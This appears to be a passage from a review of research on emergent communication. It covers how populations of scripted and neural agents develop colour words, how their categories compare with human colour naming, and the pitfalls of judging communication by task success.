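On a line or a grid, distant neighbourhoods first settle on different words, and the borders between them move slowly, so the population takes longer to agree. But agents with few contacts need to remember fewer words, because the number doesn't depend on the size of the population. In networks with short paths between agents, which many human social networks resemble, agents remember few words and agree quickly.

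Some learning rules never lead the whole population to one word. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lipowska and Lipowski, 2018) describes a model in which agents choose among given words according to weights. Both players add 1 to the weight of any word they use, and they never lower a weight. If the chance of choosing a word is proportional to its weight, the population agrees very slowly or never. If the chance is proportional to the square of the weight, an agent with weights of 3 and 1 chooses the heavier word 90 per cent of the time instead of 75. With this squared rule, a population in which everyone can meet everyone quickly settles on one word.

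On a grid of 10,000 agents, however, even this stronger preference produced only patches, each with its own word. Lipowska and Lipowski explain that weights grow until an agent can hardly change its habits, and that replacing an occasional agent with a newcomer lets the population continue towards agreement. The colour game avoids this problem by capping scores at 1.0. An agent with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 for two words can then reverse its preference after hearing the weaker word succeed three times, provided that each success also lowers the other word's score. The colour experiments by Nevens and colleagues also let every agent meet every other, so they do not test whether agreement would spread between neighbourhoods.

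### Words for things with many features

A colour is described by three numbers that all matter, but most objects have many features, and an agent doesn't know in advance which of them a new word refers to. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues extended the method to such objects in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (2024). They tested it on 20 visual features of geometric objects, 11 chemical measurements of wines, and 28 abstract features of credit card transactions.

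In place of a single point, each agent stores three numbers for every feature of a concept: a typical value μ, a spread σ, and a weight for how much the feature matters. The similarity between a concept and an object with feature values x is

similarity = sum over all features of (weight ÷ total weight) × exp(−|x − μ| / σ)

One agent's word "zapose", for example, came to depend on a single feature, residual sugar, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a spread of 1.39. A wine with exactly the typical amount has a similarity of 1, and one with 13.73 grams per litre has a similarity of 0.37. In human terms, "zapose" refers to medium sweet wines.

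When an agent invents or adopts a word, it copies all the topic's feature values and gives each feature a weight of 0.5. After each game that succeeds, or in which the hearer points to the wrong object, the agent raises the weights of the features that best distinguish the topic from the other objects and lowers the rest. A first increase takes a weight from 0.5 to 0.62, while a first decrease takes it to 0.08, so features that don't help to distinguish the topic soon lose their influence.

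The word scores still start at 0.5 and change by 0.1, but lateral inhibition is gentler. Any other word that could have singled out the topic counts as a competitor. Both the speaker and the hearer lower its score by 0.02 times its similarity in meaning to the word they used, so only near-synonyms lose close to the full 0.02. This makes sense because a word for small things and a word for round things may both pick out the same ball without being synonyms.

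Ten agents played a million games with 3 to 10 objects in view. Botoko Ekila and colleagues then tested them on new objects and measured linguistic coherence, the share of games in which the hearer would have chosen the same word as the speaker:

| | Communicative success | Linguistic coherence | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric objects | 99.7% | 93.9% | 47 |
| Wines | 99.7% | 88.7% | 53 |
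| Credit card transactions | 99.7% | 87.7% | 51 |

Coherence was lower than success in all three cases and rose more slowly during training. An agent can understand a word without preferring it, so the convention was still incomplete when almost every game succeeded.

The gap between success and coherence widened when the agents' sensors differed. When all ten agents had the same ten of the 20 visual features, success was 99.6 per cent and coherence was 92.8 per cent. When each agent had its own random selection of ten, success fell to 85.6 per cent and coherence to 59.0 per cent. Agents that lacked a feature presumably could not make full use of words that depended on it.

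Uncalibrated sensors hardly affected success or coherence, because an agent whose reading of a feature was always too high or too low by the same amount built its concepts from the same shifted readings. Random errors that changed from game to game reduced both measures more. With the stronger of two noise levels, success fell to 87.0 per cent and coherence to 46.6. This suggests that for robots with different cameras, a constant difference in colour readings should matter much less than differences that vary with the viewpoint or the light.

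The agents could also repair and extend a convention. In one experiment, every agent lost a random half of its 20 features after 500,000 games. Their success rate ended at 90.0 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for agents that had never had more than half the features. In another, agents that had learned about the geometric objects could still talk about them just as well after learning about the wines.

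### Conventions among neural networks

Each neural agent in the work of Toquebiau and colleagues stores its knowledge across the connections of two small networks, one for objects and one for words, rather than in separate word scores that it can raise or lower. The agents use both networks for speaking and listening, and adjust them after every game.

After a success, the speaker becomes more likely to use the same word in a similar situation. After a failure it learns nothing, whereas the speaker in the colour naming game lowers the score of its word. The hearer adjusts its networks to make the right object a better match for the word, and also learns to use the word for that topic when it speaks. Toquebiau and colleagues call this second kind of learning imitation. Since the words' probabilities must add up to 1, making one word more likely makes the others less likely, much as Steels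 and Belpaeme's hearer weakens its other words for a category.

To measure conventionality, Toquebiau and colleagues show all the agents the same scene and topic and calculate the probability that two randomly chosen agents say the same word. If seven out of ten agents say one word and three say another, the probability is

(7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 0.53

One of their four datasets consists of scenes with three coloured patches. On this dataset, populations of ten agents gave the following averages after two million games:

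| | Success | Conventionality | Words that make up 95% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.1% | 93.2% | 8.8 |
| No imitation | 99.5% | 76.5% | 20.5 |
| Speakers ignore the other objects | 85.5% | 52.4% | 21.9 |
| Half only speak, half only listen | 97.4% | 5.8% | 30.4 |

In the last population, different speakers used different words for the same colours, and the hearers learned to understand them all. The speakers never listened, so they couldn't learn each other's words, and their own words worked well enough. In Lewis's terms, the agents had solved their coordination problem without a population-wide convention for what to call each colour.

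Adding imitation made little difference. On a harder dataset of celebrity photographs, Toquebiau and colleagues found that it raised conventionality in the population with fixed roles only from 13.8 to 18.9 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for the full model. Switching between speaking and listening, which was part of language games from the start, appears to be what turns successful communication into a shared way of speaking, because an agent that has learned a word as a hearer can then pass it on as a speaker.

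The model also works in large populations. With photographs of everyday scenes and about 100,000 games per agent, conventionality was 91.2 per cent with 10 agents and 92.0 per cent with 1,000, while success fell from 99.0 to 95.9 per cent. This is consistent with the finding that larger populations need more games per agent to agree. In the minimal naming game, a population 100 times larger would need about ten times as many games per agent, but 100,000 may have been enough for all the populations here.

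A convention also helps newcomers. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on the coloured patches with different amounts of imitation until success reached 95 per cent, then added a new agent that only listened. The newcomer needed about 10,000 games on average to reach the same level of success in populations without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the most imitation. This is partly because more conventional populations use fewer words, so a newcomer has less to learn. The experiment does not separate this effect from the benefit of hearing everyone use the same word for the same thing.

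Each of these agents starts with the same 100 symbols, whereas the colour naming robots invent their words. Random initial settings in each agent's networks determine how it first uses the symbols. Toquebiau and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the model can show about invention. In the full model, the number of symbols matters little once there are enough. On the celebrity photographs, the agents ended up regularly using 31 to 35 words whether they started with 35 symbols or 500. In populations with fixed roles, having more symbols led speakers to use more words and agree less, and conventionality fell from 80.5 per cent with 10 symbols to 6.1 per cent with 500.

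## Resemblance to human colour naming as evidence

A convention could have turned out differently, so it seems significant when artificial agents, left to agree among themselves, divide colours much as people do. Some researchers use such resemblances to argue about the origins of human colour words. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Agents in a model arrive at colour categories like those of people.
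2. They do so because of particular pressures in the model, such as the need to be understood.
3. The same pressures act on people.
4. Those pressures therefore help to explain why people name colours as they do.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and any of them may be false. Two sets of categories may look alike by one measure and different by another. The likeness may come from something other than the pressure the researcher is studying, such as the shape of colour space. And people may have arrived at similar categories for different reasons.

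### Clusters from photographs and from random colours

In 2001, Yendrikhovskij argued that languages have similar colour categories because people live among similar colours. The evidence came from a program that sorted 10,000 pixels from pictures of nature into clusters. The cluster centres correlated with English colour categories, with correlations ranging from 0.762 for lightness to 0.999 for hue.

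If the argument is right, colours without the patterns of the natural world should give a clearly worse match to human colour naming. Bleys and Belpaeme tested this by comparing clusters from three sets of colours: one taken from photographs of nature, one from photographs of cities and one chosen at random.

Each set contained 25,000 colours. A program chose 11 colours as provisional centres, assigned every colour to the nearest centre, and moved each centre to the average of its colours. It repeated the last two steps until nothing changed. Because the result depends on the starting colours, the outcomes of 1,000 runs were combined.

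They then paired the clusters with the 11 English categories and calculated a rank correlation for each axis. It is 1 if both sets come in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used the clusters to name 100 chips on whose names English speakers had agreed unanimously, much like the test of the robots' categories. In L\*a\*b\* space, the results were as follows:

| Source of the clusters | Correlation, lightness | Correlation, hue | Chips named as in English |
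|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 0.785 | 0.636 | 45 |
| City photographs | 0.935 | 0.345 | 48 |
| Random colours | 0.411 | 0.709 | 20 |
| English categories themselves | – | – | 83 |

Random colours gave the best match for hue, where Yendrikhovskij's result had looked strongest. Photographs helped with lightness, and their clusters matched English speakers' names for more than twice as many chips, so the environment contributes something. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on the measure, since the clusters with the highest hue correlation matched English speakers' names for only 20 chips.

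Bleys attributes the match for random colours to the colour space and the clustering method. The colours a screen can show form an irregular solid in L\*a\*b\* space. For example, the most vivid yellow is very light and the most vivid blue is dark. Clusters that divide this solid have to spread out, so some will probably lie towards its protruding corners, where English also has categories.

Pairing clusters with human categories can raise the correlation further. Suppose three clusters have lightness values of 40, 50 and 60, and three human categories have values of 10, 45 and 95. The closest pairing matches darkest with darkest and lightest with lightest. The rank correlation is then 1, although two clusters are at least 30 away from their partners. The effect should be weaker with three axes, but it also raises the correlation for random colours. A high correlation with human categories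 therefore means little unless it is compared with the correlation for random colours.

### Whether words make categories more human

Bleys compared agents not only with English but also with the 110 languages of the World Color Survey. He ran simulations with and without words, using either random colours or colours from nature photographs. Each of the four conditions had 105 runs with ten agents, which saw three colours at a time.

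Bleys plotted on the Munsell chart where the agents' categories fell most often, and took the ten highest peaks. He compared them with the ten highest peaks for human languages, using the Hausdorff distance. To calculate it, one finds the distance from each peak to the nearest peak in the other set, in both directions, and keeps only the largest of these distances. A lower figure means a closer match:

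| | Without words | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Colours from nature photographs | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Because the measure keeps only the largest distance, a single badly matched peak determines each figure. The distance 5.10 is √(5² + 1²), or five columns and one row on the chart, and 5.39 is √(5² + 2²), or five columns and two rows. The entire benefit of words could therefore come from one peak being one row closer to its human counterpart. Bleys calls the additional effect of language "rather limited". Words made a large difference to whether members of a population shared their categories, but hardly any to whether those categories resembled human ones.

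Colours from nature made the match worse here, although they had improved it in the clustering test. Photographs of nature contain mostly dull colours, while most of the survey's chart shows each hue at its most vivid for a given lightness. This may be why agents that saw the whole range of colours came closer to the survey's peaks. Whether colours from nature make the agents' categories more like human ones therefore depends on the human data and the measure used.

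### The category game

One can test whether separate populations of agents resemble each other as much as human languages do, rather than whether the agents' categories lie where human ones do. In 2003 Paul Kay and Terry Regier measured the resemblance between human languages in the World Color Survey. For every pair of languages, they added up the distances from each colour term in one language to the nearest term in the other. They then made 1,000 artificial data sets by randomly rotating the original data in colour space. The terms in these sets were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as in the real languages, so human colour terms cluster more than expected by chance, but only moderately.

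*Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories* (Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, 2008) introduced the category game, the model that reproduced this figure. Each colour in the game is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its wavelength. Every agent starts with one unnamed category that covers the whole range. Suppose a speaker sees colours at 0.30 and 0.70 and has to name the first. Both fall into its only category, so it splits the category, for example at 0.5, and invents a word for each part.

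In later splits, each part also keeps the old category's words. The speaker says the word that last worked for the category, or the new word if the category is new. The hearer picks a colour from a category it links to that word. After a failure, the hearer learns the word for the topic's category. After a success, both agents delete all their other words for the category they used.

The agents develop two layers of categories, perceptual and linguistic. They make many fine perceptual categories to tell colours apart, but a word can spread from one of these to its neighbours. Neighbouring categories that share a word form a linguistic category. Populations end up with roughly 10 to 20 linguistic categories, even when the agents could distinguish thousands of colours.

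In *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009) then added the fact that people can distinguish finer differences in some parts of the spectrum than in others. In "human worlds", the minimum distance between two colours in a game followed the human just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can detect at each point in the spectrum. In "neutral worlds", the minimum was 0.0143 everywhere, the average of the human values. Each world consisted of 50 separate populations of 50 agents.

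Categories in neutral worlds were about 1.14 times as dispersed as in human worlds, almost exactly the ratio for the real languages. Because the two kinds of world differed in only one respect, this experiment is much better evidence of a cause within the model than a correlation would be. Baronchelli and colleagues conclude that communication among agents with a simple shared perceptual bias is enough to produce universal tendencies.

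But the agreement is in a single number, which measures how much populations resemble each other, not whether their categories lie where human ones do. The agents perceive colour on only one dimension, so they cannot have categories for black, white, brown or pink. Any uneven curve shared by all populations would also be expected to reduce dispersion somewhat, because when all parts of the spectrum are alike, each population can put its boundaries anywhere. The evidence that human vision in particular matters is therefore the size of the effect. Baronchelli and colleagues report that it stayed within 10 per cent of the human result when they changed the settings. If that refers to the ratio, the ratio could be anywhere between about 1.03 and 1.25.

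A later simulation used all three dimensions of colour and compared human perceptual constraints with randomised ones. According to *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, the two produced different patterns of categories, and communication did not override the influence of perception. This is better evidence that the particular shape of human colour perception matters, because the agents with randomised constraints also had uneven perception.

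### Names as a compromise between simplicity and precision

Another explanation starts from efficiency. A language with one colour word is very simple but tells the hearer nothing, while a language with a word for every shade is precise but unwieldy. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, propose that languages are about as precise as their level of complexity allows. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, turns this into a quantity that an efficient naming system minimises:

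F = I(M; W) − β × I(U; W)

M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is the colour. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The first term measures complexity, or how much detail about the speaker's meaning goes into the word. The second measures accuracy, or how much the hearer learns about the colour from the word. β sets the weight given to accuracy.

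M and U differ because perception is imprecise. A speaker who sees one shade of red has a small range of similar reds in mind, which the model represents as a bell-shaped distribution in L\*a\*b\* space.

Suppose there are only four colours, two reds and two blues, all equally common. A speaker who sees one of the reds is 75 per cent sure which red it is and gives the other red 25 per cent, and the same holds for the blues. Four possible vocabularies then score as follows, with lower values of F being better:

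| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F if β = 1.1 | F if β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A word for the reds and a word for the blues | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | −5.00 |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 | 0.19 | 0.79 | −0.13 |
| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 | 0.69 | −5.13 |

If β is 1.1, the words for "red" and "blue" are best. Giving every colour its own word would add another bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, which is worthwhile only if β is above about 5.3. The vocabulary that mixes reds with blues is never best, because it is as complex as "red" and "blue" but much less accurate.

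Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this measure to the 110 languages of the World Color Survey and to American English, and all came close to the theoretical limit. The average deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by counting common colour words. The calculated systems also looked much like the real ones, even though only β varied from language to language.

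The calculation requires an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from the same survey. To guard against circularity, they tested the theory on languages they had left out of the estimate.

### Neural agents reach the same efficiency

The information bottleneck describes an optimum but not how a population would reach it. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, tried to supply a mechanism with two neural networks. The speaker sees one of the survey's 330 chips and sends one of up to 50 words, and the listener has to find the chip on the whole chart. Both receive a reward that depends on the distance d between the listener's guess and the right chip:

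reward = exp(−0.001 × d²)

A guess 10 units away from the right colour chip earns 0.90, and one 40 units away earns 0.20. Noise in the speaker's perception leads the two agents to settle on fewer words. In 250 runs with different amounts of noise, the agents' languages were about as efficient as human languages with the same number of colour words.

Their colour maps were less human. To compare maps, Kågebäck and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two maps agree on which chips share a name. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for agreement at chance level. They also made maps by clustering the chips directly in L\*a\*b\* space, without any agents:

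| Number of colour words | Two human languages | Human languages and agents | Human languages and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.701 | 0.173 | 0.385 |
| 6 | 0.528 | 0.277 | 0.396 |
| 9 | 0.584 | 0.321 | 0.399 |
| 11 | 0.472 | 0.309 | 0.371 |

For every number of words from 3 to 11, clustering based on colour space alone came closer to human colour naming than communicating agents did. The agents' resemblance to humans is therefore poor evidence that communication shaped human colour categories.

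Languages acquire colour words in a relatively fixed order, which *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) counts among the important findings about human colour naming. Kågebäck and colleagues report that this order did not appear clearly as their agents' vocabularies grew.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) uses an easier game in which the listener chooses between two chips. The speaker had 1,024 words, more than enough to name every chip separately, but the agents developed systems with a complexity of 0.84 to 2.8 bits, close to the human range. These systems were nearly as accurate as the theory allows.

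The agents' naming systems were too simple for them to succeed in every game. Chaabouni and colleagues built other naming systems by clustering, and the ones that never failed had a complexity of at least 3.12 to 5.39 bits, depending on how similar the two chips could be. The most successful agents used only 2.17 to 2.68 bits and succeeded in 95 to 99 per cent of games.

To find out what kept the systems simple, Chaabouni and colleagues changed how the agents exchanged messages during training. In some runs the speaker had to choose a single word, while in others it could send a blend of several. Allowing more blending made the naming systems more complex, and the most blending also made them clearly less efficient. Because the experimenters controlled the amount of blending directly, the result supports the causal claim that, in this model, having to use separate words helps keep the systems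 simple and efficient.

Chaabouni and colleagues infer that efficient colour naming does not depend on biological constraints specific to humans. This inference is somewhat too strong, because both their agents and their measure of efficiency rely on L\*a\*b\* space, which is based on human perception of colour similarity.

### Efficient systems unlike any known language

Near-optimal efficiency is easy to achieve. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial naming systems by placing between 3 and 10 prototypes at random on the colour chart. These systems tended to be more efficient than the human languages in the survey, but 38 per cent of them were quite unlike any of those languages. Agents may therefore name colours efficiently but in a way that no known human population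 does.

Many colour naming systems are efficient, and Carlsson and colleagues looked for a process that leads to the human-like ones. They combined communication with iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the output of the previous one. A new speaker learns from 300 examples of how the last speaker named colours. Some colour chips repeat, and the speaker never sees all 330. A new listener then learns from this speaker, and the two play the naming game together and both adjust. Finally, the speaker produces examples for the next generation. The process runs for up to 250 generations.

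When agents only learned from their predecessors, the systems tended to be too simple, and about 6 per cent of runs ended with one word for all colours. When a single pair of agents only communicated, the systems often became more complex than any in the survey. When agents did both, every system fell within the human range of complexity, and the systems resembled human languages more than the random ones did. Carlsson and colleagues also started the process from 302 of the random systems that were unlike any language. On a scale where 0 means identical, their average difference from the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

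Languages with three colour words provide a more demanding test, because the most efficient three-word system according to the information bottleneck differs from those people use. Most of the three-word systems from the combined process resembled the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the theoretical optimum. Reproducing this human departure from the optimum is better evidence for the process than reproducing efficiency, which even random systems have.

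It is less clear that communication alone makes naming too complex. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents communicated without iterated learning, but their naming systems stayed close to the human range. Differences between the games may explain the difference in results, because a listener that has to find a chip on the whole chart benefits more from precise words than one that chooses between two chips. If so, the apparent need for iterated learning depends partly on which game better represents how people use colour words.

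*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained explicitly to balance success in the game against informativeness and complexity. Carlsson and colleagues note that a 2022 version of this approach produced colour systems that were nearly optimal and similar to human ones. It did so by rewarding the agents for something close to the information bottleneck itself. This supports the idea that efficiency can produce human-like naming, but doesn't explain why a population of speakers would pursue efficiency.

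### Agents that start with English

All these agents began without any words. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) instead trained neural agents on English first and then studied what communication changed. The training data were about 12,400 rounds of a game in which people described one of three colours to a partner, all of them rounds that succeeded with a single word. The agents then played the same kind of game with each other on newly generated colours, with only success or failure as feedback.

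People in this game choose more specific words when the other two colours are similar, such as "sage" for a green among other greens. Agents that could see all three colours learned this habit from human examples. Agents that had learned English without seeing the other colours developed it later, by playing with all three in view. The habit can therefore come from either human data or interaction.

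Interaction also changed the meanings of the English words. Before the games, one agent used "olive" for a colour that a person had called "sage", and afterwards it used "gray". The same agent switched from "brown" to "concrete" for a colour that a person had called "mauve".

Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, examined these changes more closely and tried two remedies. They repeated examples of rare colour words until each word had at least 100 examples, and they had the speaker play with 30 listeners in turn instead of one. Drift is the average distance in L\*a\*b\* space between the agents' and the human prototypes for the same words.

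They also measured convexity. A category is convex if every colour on a straight line between two of its members also belongs to it. To calculate the score, they found the smallest convex region containing each word's category, took the share of colours in that region that belong to the category, and averaged these shares over all the words.

| | Successful games | Colour words in use | Convexity | Drift |
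|---|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 87% | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Then games with one listener | 94% | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| English examples, rare words repeated | 86% | 28.6 | 0.60 | 12.2 |
| Then games with 30 listeners | 92% | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| People | – | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

In the original set-up, games more than doubled the number of words the agents used, which made their vocabulary look more human. But once the agents had seen enough examples of rare words, they used nearly 29 words before playing any games, and the games added only about one more. Much of the human-like vocabulary can therefore come directly from the human data.

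Games made communication more successful but moved the words far from their English meanings. A drift of 39.7 is about the distance between the blue and blue-green objects that Bleys's robot recorded. Playing with 30 listeners made the categories more compact, but the drift remained almost as large. Zhang and colleagues consider this combination the most human-like overall, which is reasonable if vocabulary size and category shape matter more than what each word means.

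Vision-language models are a useful contrast because they learn colour words from human data, in the form of images paired with text, without playing a naming game. Their agreement with people therefore reveals nothing about why human colour names arose. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the models agree well with people on typical examples of colours but diverge considerably on less typical ones.

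### Whether the same pressures act on people

Colour categories can also arise in networks that never communicate. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes one that was trained only to recognise objects. Perception, communication, learning across generations and object recognition are thus all possible sources of colour categories, and all four occur in people. A model can show that one of them is enough under certain conditions, but measuring how much each contributes to human colour categories requires experiments with people.

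Carlsson and colleagues cite a 2013 iterated learning experiment by Jing Xu and others, in which people learned a randomly generated colour naming system and passed on what they learned to the next person. Over successive learners, the systems became more like those in the World Color Survey. This is direct evidence that human learning can push colour naming in that direction, although the participants presumably knew the colour words of their own language, which could have influenced what they passed on.

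Chaabouni and colleagues propose a similar test for the effect of using separate words, in which people would communicate with signals that can vary continuously, such as whistles or drawings. If their account applies to people, categories should become simpler and more efficient as participants start to use a fixed set of distinct signals.

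## What communicative success does and does not show

Whether or not the agents' colour names resemble human ones, a rising curve of communicative success can seem to support any of four claims:

- The agents solve the task, picking the topic more often than they would by guessing.
- The words help them to solve it.
- The agents share a code, so each of them uses and understands the words as the others do.
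- Their categories match, so they would put the border between green and blue in the same place.

A high success rate is direct evidence only that the agents solve the task, and even that conclusion requires comparing the rate with the score expected from guessing.

### What a poor code can score

Suppose there are six colours, and each game shows three of them. The agents have only two words, one for red, orange and yellow and one for green, blue and purple. The hearer knows both words and guesses among the objects that fit the word it hears.

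If the scene contains red, yellow and blue, the hearer always finds the blue object and finds the red or yellow one half the time, so its average is 2/3. The same holds for any scene that needs both words, and 18 of the 20 possible scenes do. In the other two, all three objects have the same name and the hearer succeeds 1/3 of the time. Overall success is

0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63

This is nearly twice the 33 per cent that a hearer would get by chance, although the code cannot tell red from yellow. In general, the success rate is the average number of different words that the objects in a scene call for, divided by the number of objects:

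| Code for six colours | Two objects shown | Three shown | All six shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything (chance) | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Two words, three colours each | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| Three words, two colours each | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Six words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 80 per cent could therefore come from a two-word or a three-word code, depending on the scenes. Correcting for chance does not remove this dependence on the scenes. The two-word code closes 60 per cent of the gap between chance and a perfect score when two objects are shown, 45 per cent with three, and 20 per cent with six.

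In the scripted game of Nevens and colleagues, agents would not stay at two words, because a speaker that can't single out the topic creates a new category. Neural agents have no such rule. Many neural experiments use only two objects, which makes the test very easy, but in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) the receiver has to find the target among 128 images. If agents had ten equally common words for a large collection of images, they would succeed in 95 per cent of games with two images but in only 8 per cent with 128. Success also depends on how similar the objects are. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, point out that the same message and listener can produce very different scores when the other images change.

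Agents can also score well while disagreeing about what some words mean. Suppose both agents have all six words, but the hearer has swapped the words for red and orange. When it hears the speaker's word for red, it looks for an orange object, and if there isn't one it chooses the closest colour, which is red. The game fails only if red and orange appear together and one of them is the topic. With three objects shown, that happens in 13 per cent of games, so the agents succeed 87 per cent of the time even though the hearer misunderstands two of the six words.

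### The two ends of the curve

Success in the scripted game starts at zero because hearers make no guess until they know a word, so the success rate combines two things:

success = share of games in which the hearer knows the word × share of those games in which it picks the topic

A success rate of 63 per cent might come from hearers that know 63 per cent of the words they hear and always understand them, or from hearers that know every word of the two-word code. The first population needs to learn more words, and the second needs finer categories. An experimenter can tell them apart by counting the games in which the hearer made no guess.

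At the other end of the curve, borderline colours can keep success below 100 per cent. For example, on a scale from 0 for yellowish green to 1 for blue, the speaker's prototype for green might be at 0.36 and the hearer's at 0.30. If the topic is a bluish green at 0.48 and the other object is at 0.20, the topic is closer to the speaker's prototype (0.12 against 0.16), so the speaker uses its word for green. But the other object is closer to the hearer's prototype (0.10 against 0.18), so the hearer picks the wrong one. The same two agents would have succeeded if the topic had been a more typical green at 0.35.

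Borderline colours usually kept success below 100 per cent in the simulations of Steels and Belpaeme. The six monsters used by Nevens and colleagues had clearly different colours, and success reached 100 per cent. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the test contained no borderline colours.

### Whether the words do any work

A word can carry information that the receiver does not use. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of neural agents on games in which the two agents' actions together determined both agents' rewards. The table of rewards changed every round, both agents saw all of it, and each could send a message before acting.

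To measure signalling, they used speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = sum over all a and m of p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m))]

It is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. Lowe and colleagues compared normal training with three variations:

| Speaker consistency | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
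|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Agents receive random messages instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When the messages were not delivered, they predicted the sender's actions just as well, and rewards hardly changed. The correlation came from the design of the network, whose shared layers sorted situations by the action the agent was about to take. Even an untrained message output partly reflected that sorting. The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the table of rewards.

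This failure is unlikely in a colour naming game. Lowe and colleagues accept task success as an adequate measure in games where agents only send and interpret messages, because the hearer has no other way to find the topic. This reasoning applies only if the actual experiment gives the hearer no other cues. If speakers chose the most vivid object as the topic in 60 per cent of games, a hearer could score 60 per cent by always pointing to the most vivid object. In the 1997 experiment with Lego vehicles, the speaker turned towards the topic before it spoke.

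Such leaks can affect only one part of a task. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports on agents that must each get two actions right, one that depends on their own state and one that depends on their partner's. They got the first right 97.5 per cent of the time with or without messages. Messages raised the rate of getting both right from 32.5 to 90.0 per cent, closing about 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. From the combined figures alone, a reader might think the messages helped with both actions.

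Blocking the words, the obvious control, can give misleading results. In the scripted game, a hearer that receives no word makes no guess, so success falls to zero even if the hearer could have found the topic in another way. A neural network may fail only because it never received an empty message in training. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training one set of agents with messages and another without, instead of cutting the channel afterwards. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that a channel gives a network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the agents do not communicate. Training with scrambled messages avoids both problems because the network keeps its size and still receives input. In a colour game with three objects and no leaks, scrambling the words should reduce success to 33 per cent.

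The most direct test is to change the word while keeping the scene the same. If the hearer then points to a different object, the word caused the change. Lowe and colleagues based a measure on this idea, called the causal influence of communication. Their agents scored within 2 per cent of the lowest possible value in 89 per cent of games with two actions and in over 99 per cent of games with eight.

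A test of whether the hearer is listening should change the word while keeping the scene the same. Suppose that a hearer always understands "fusemo" as green and that green objects appear equally often on the left, in the middle and on the right. Averaged over many scenes, "fusemo" is unrelated to where the hearer points, so a measure that ignores the scene would show no listening. The test should also check that the hearer points to the right object. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand, and a hearer that reacted to words at random would meet it. In a colour game, changing the word for green to the word for blue should move the hearer's choice to the blue object.

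### Codes without categories

Words can help agents find the right object without standing for the categories a researcher has in mind. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which neural agents talk about photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender sees two photographs, one of which is the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver then chooses between the two. Both agents see the same photographs in one version, while in the other they see different photographs of the same kinds of thing, which was meant to make them communicate about the kind of thing, such as beavers, and not about details of one picture.

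After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the agents on random noise, which depicts nothing. Chance was 50 per cent:

| | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Trained on different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents communicated about noise nearly as well as about the photographs, and those trained on different photographs did slightly better on noise than on their own task, so they cannot have relied on concepts of objects such as beavers. Their internal representations correlated closely with each other (0.98 in the version with shared photographs) but much less with the image features they received (0.33). For example, the sender came to represent a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically, but two similar avocados very differently.

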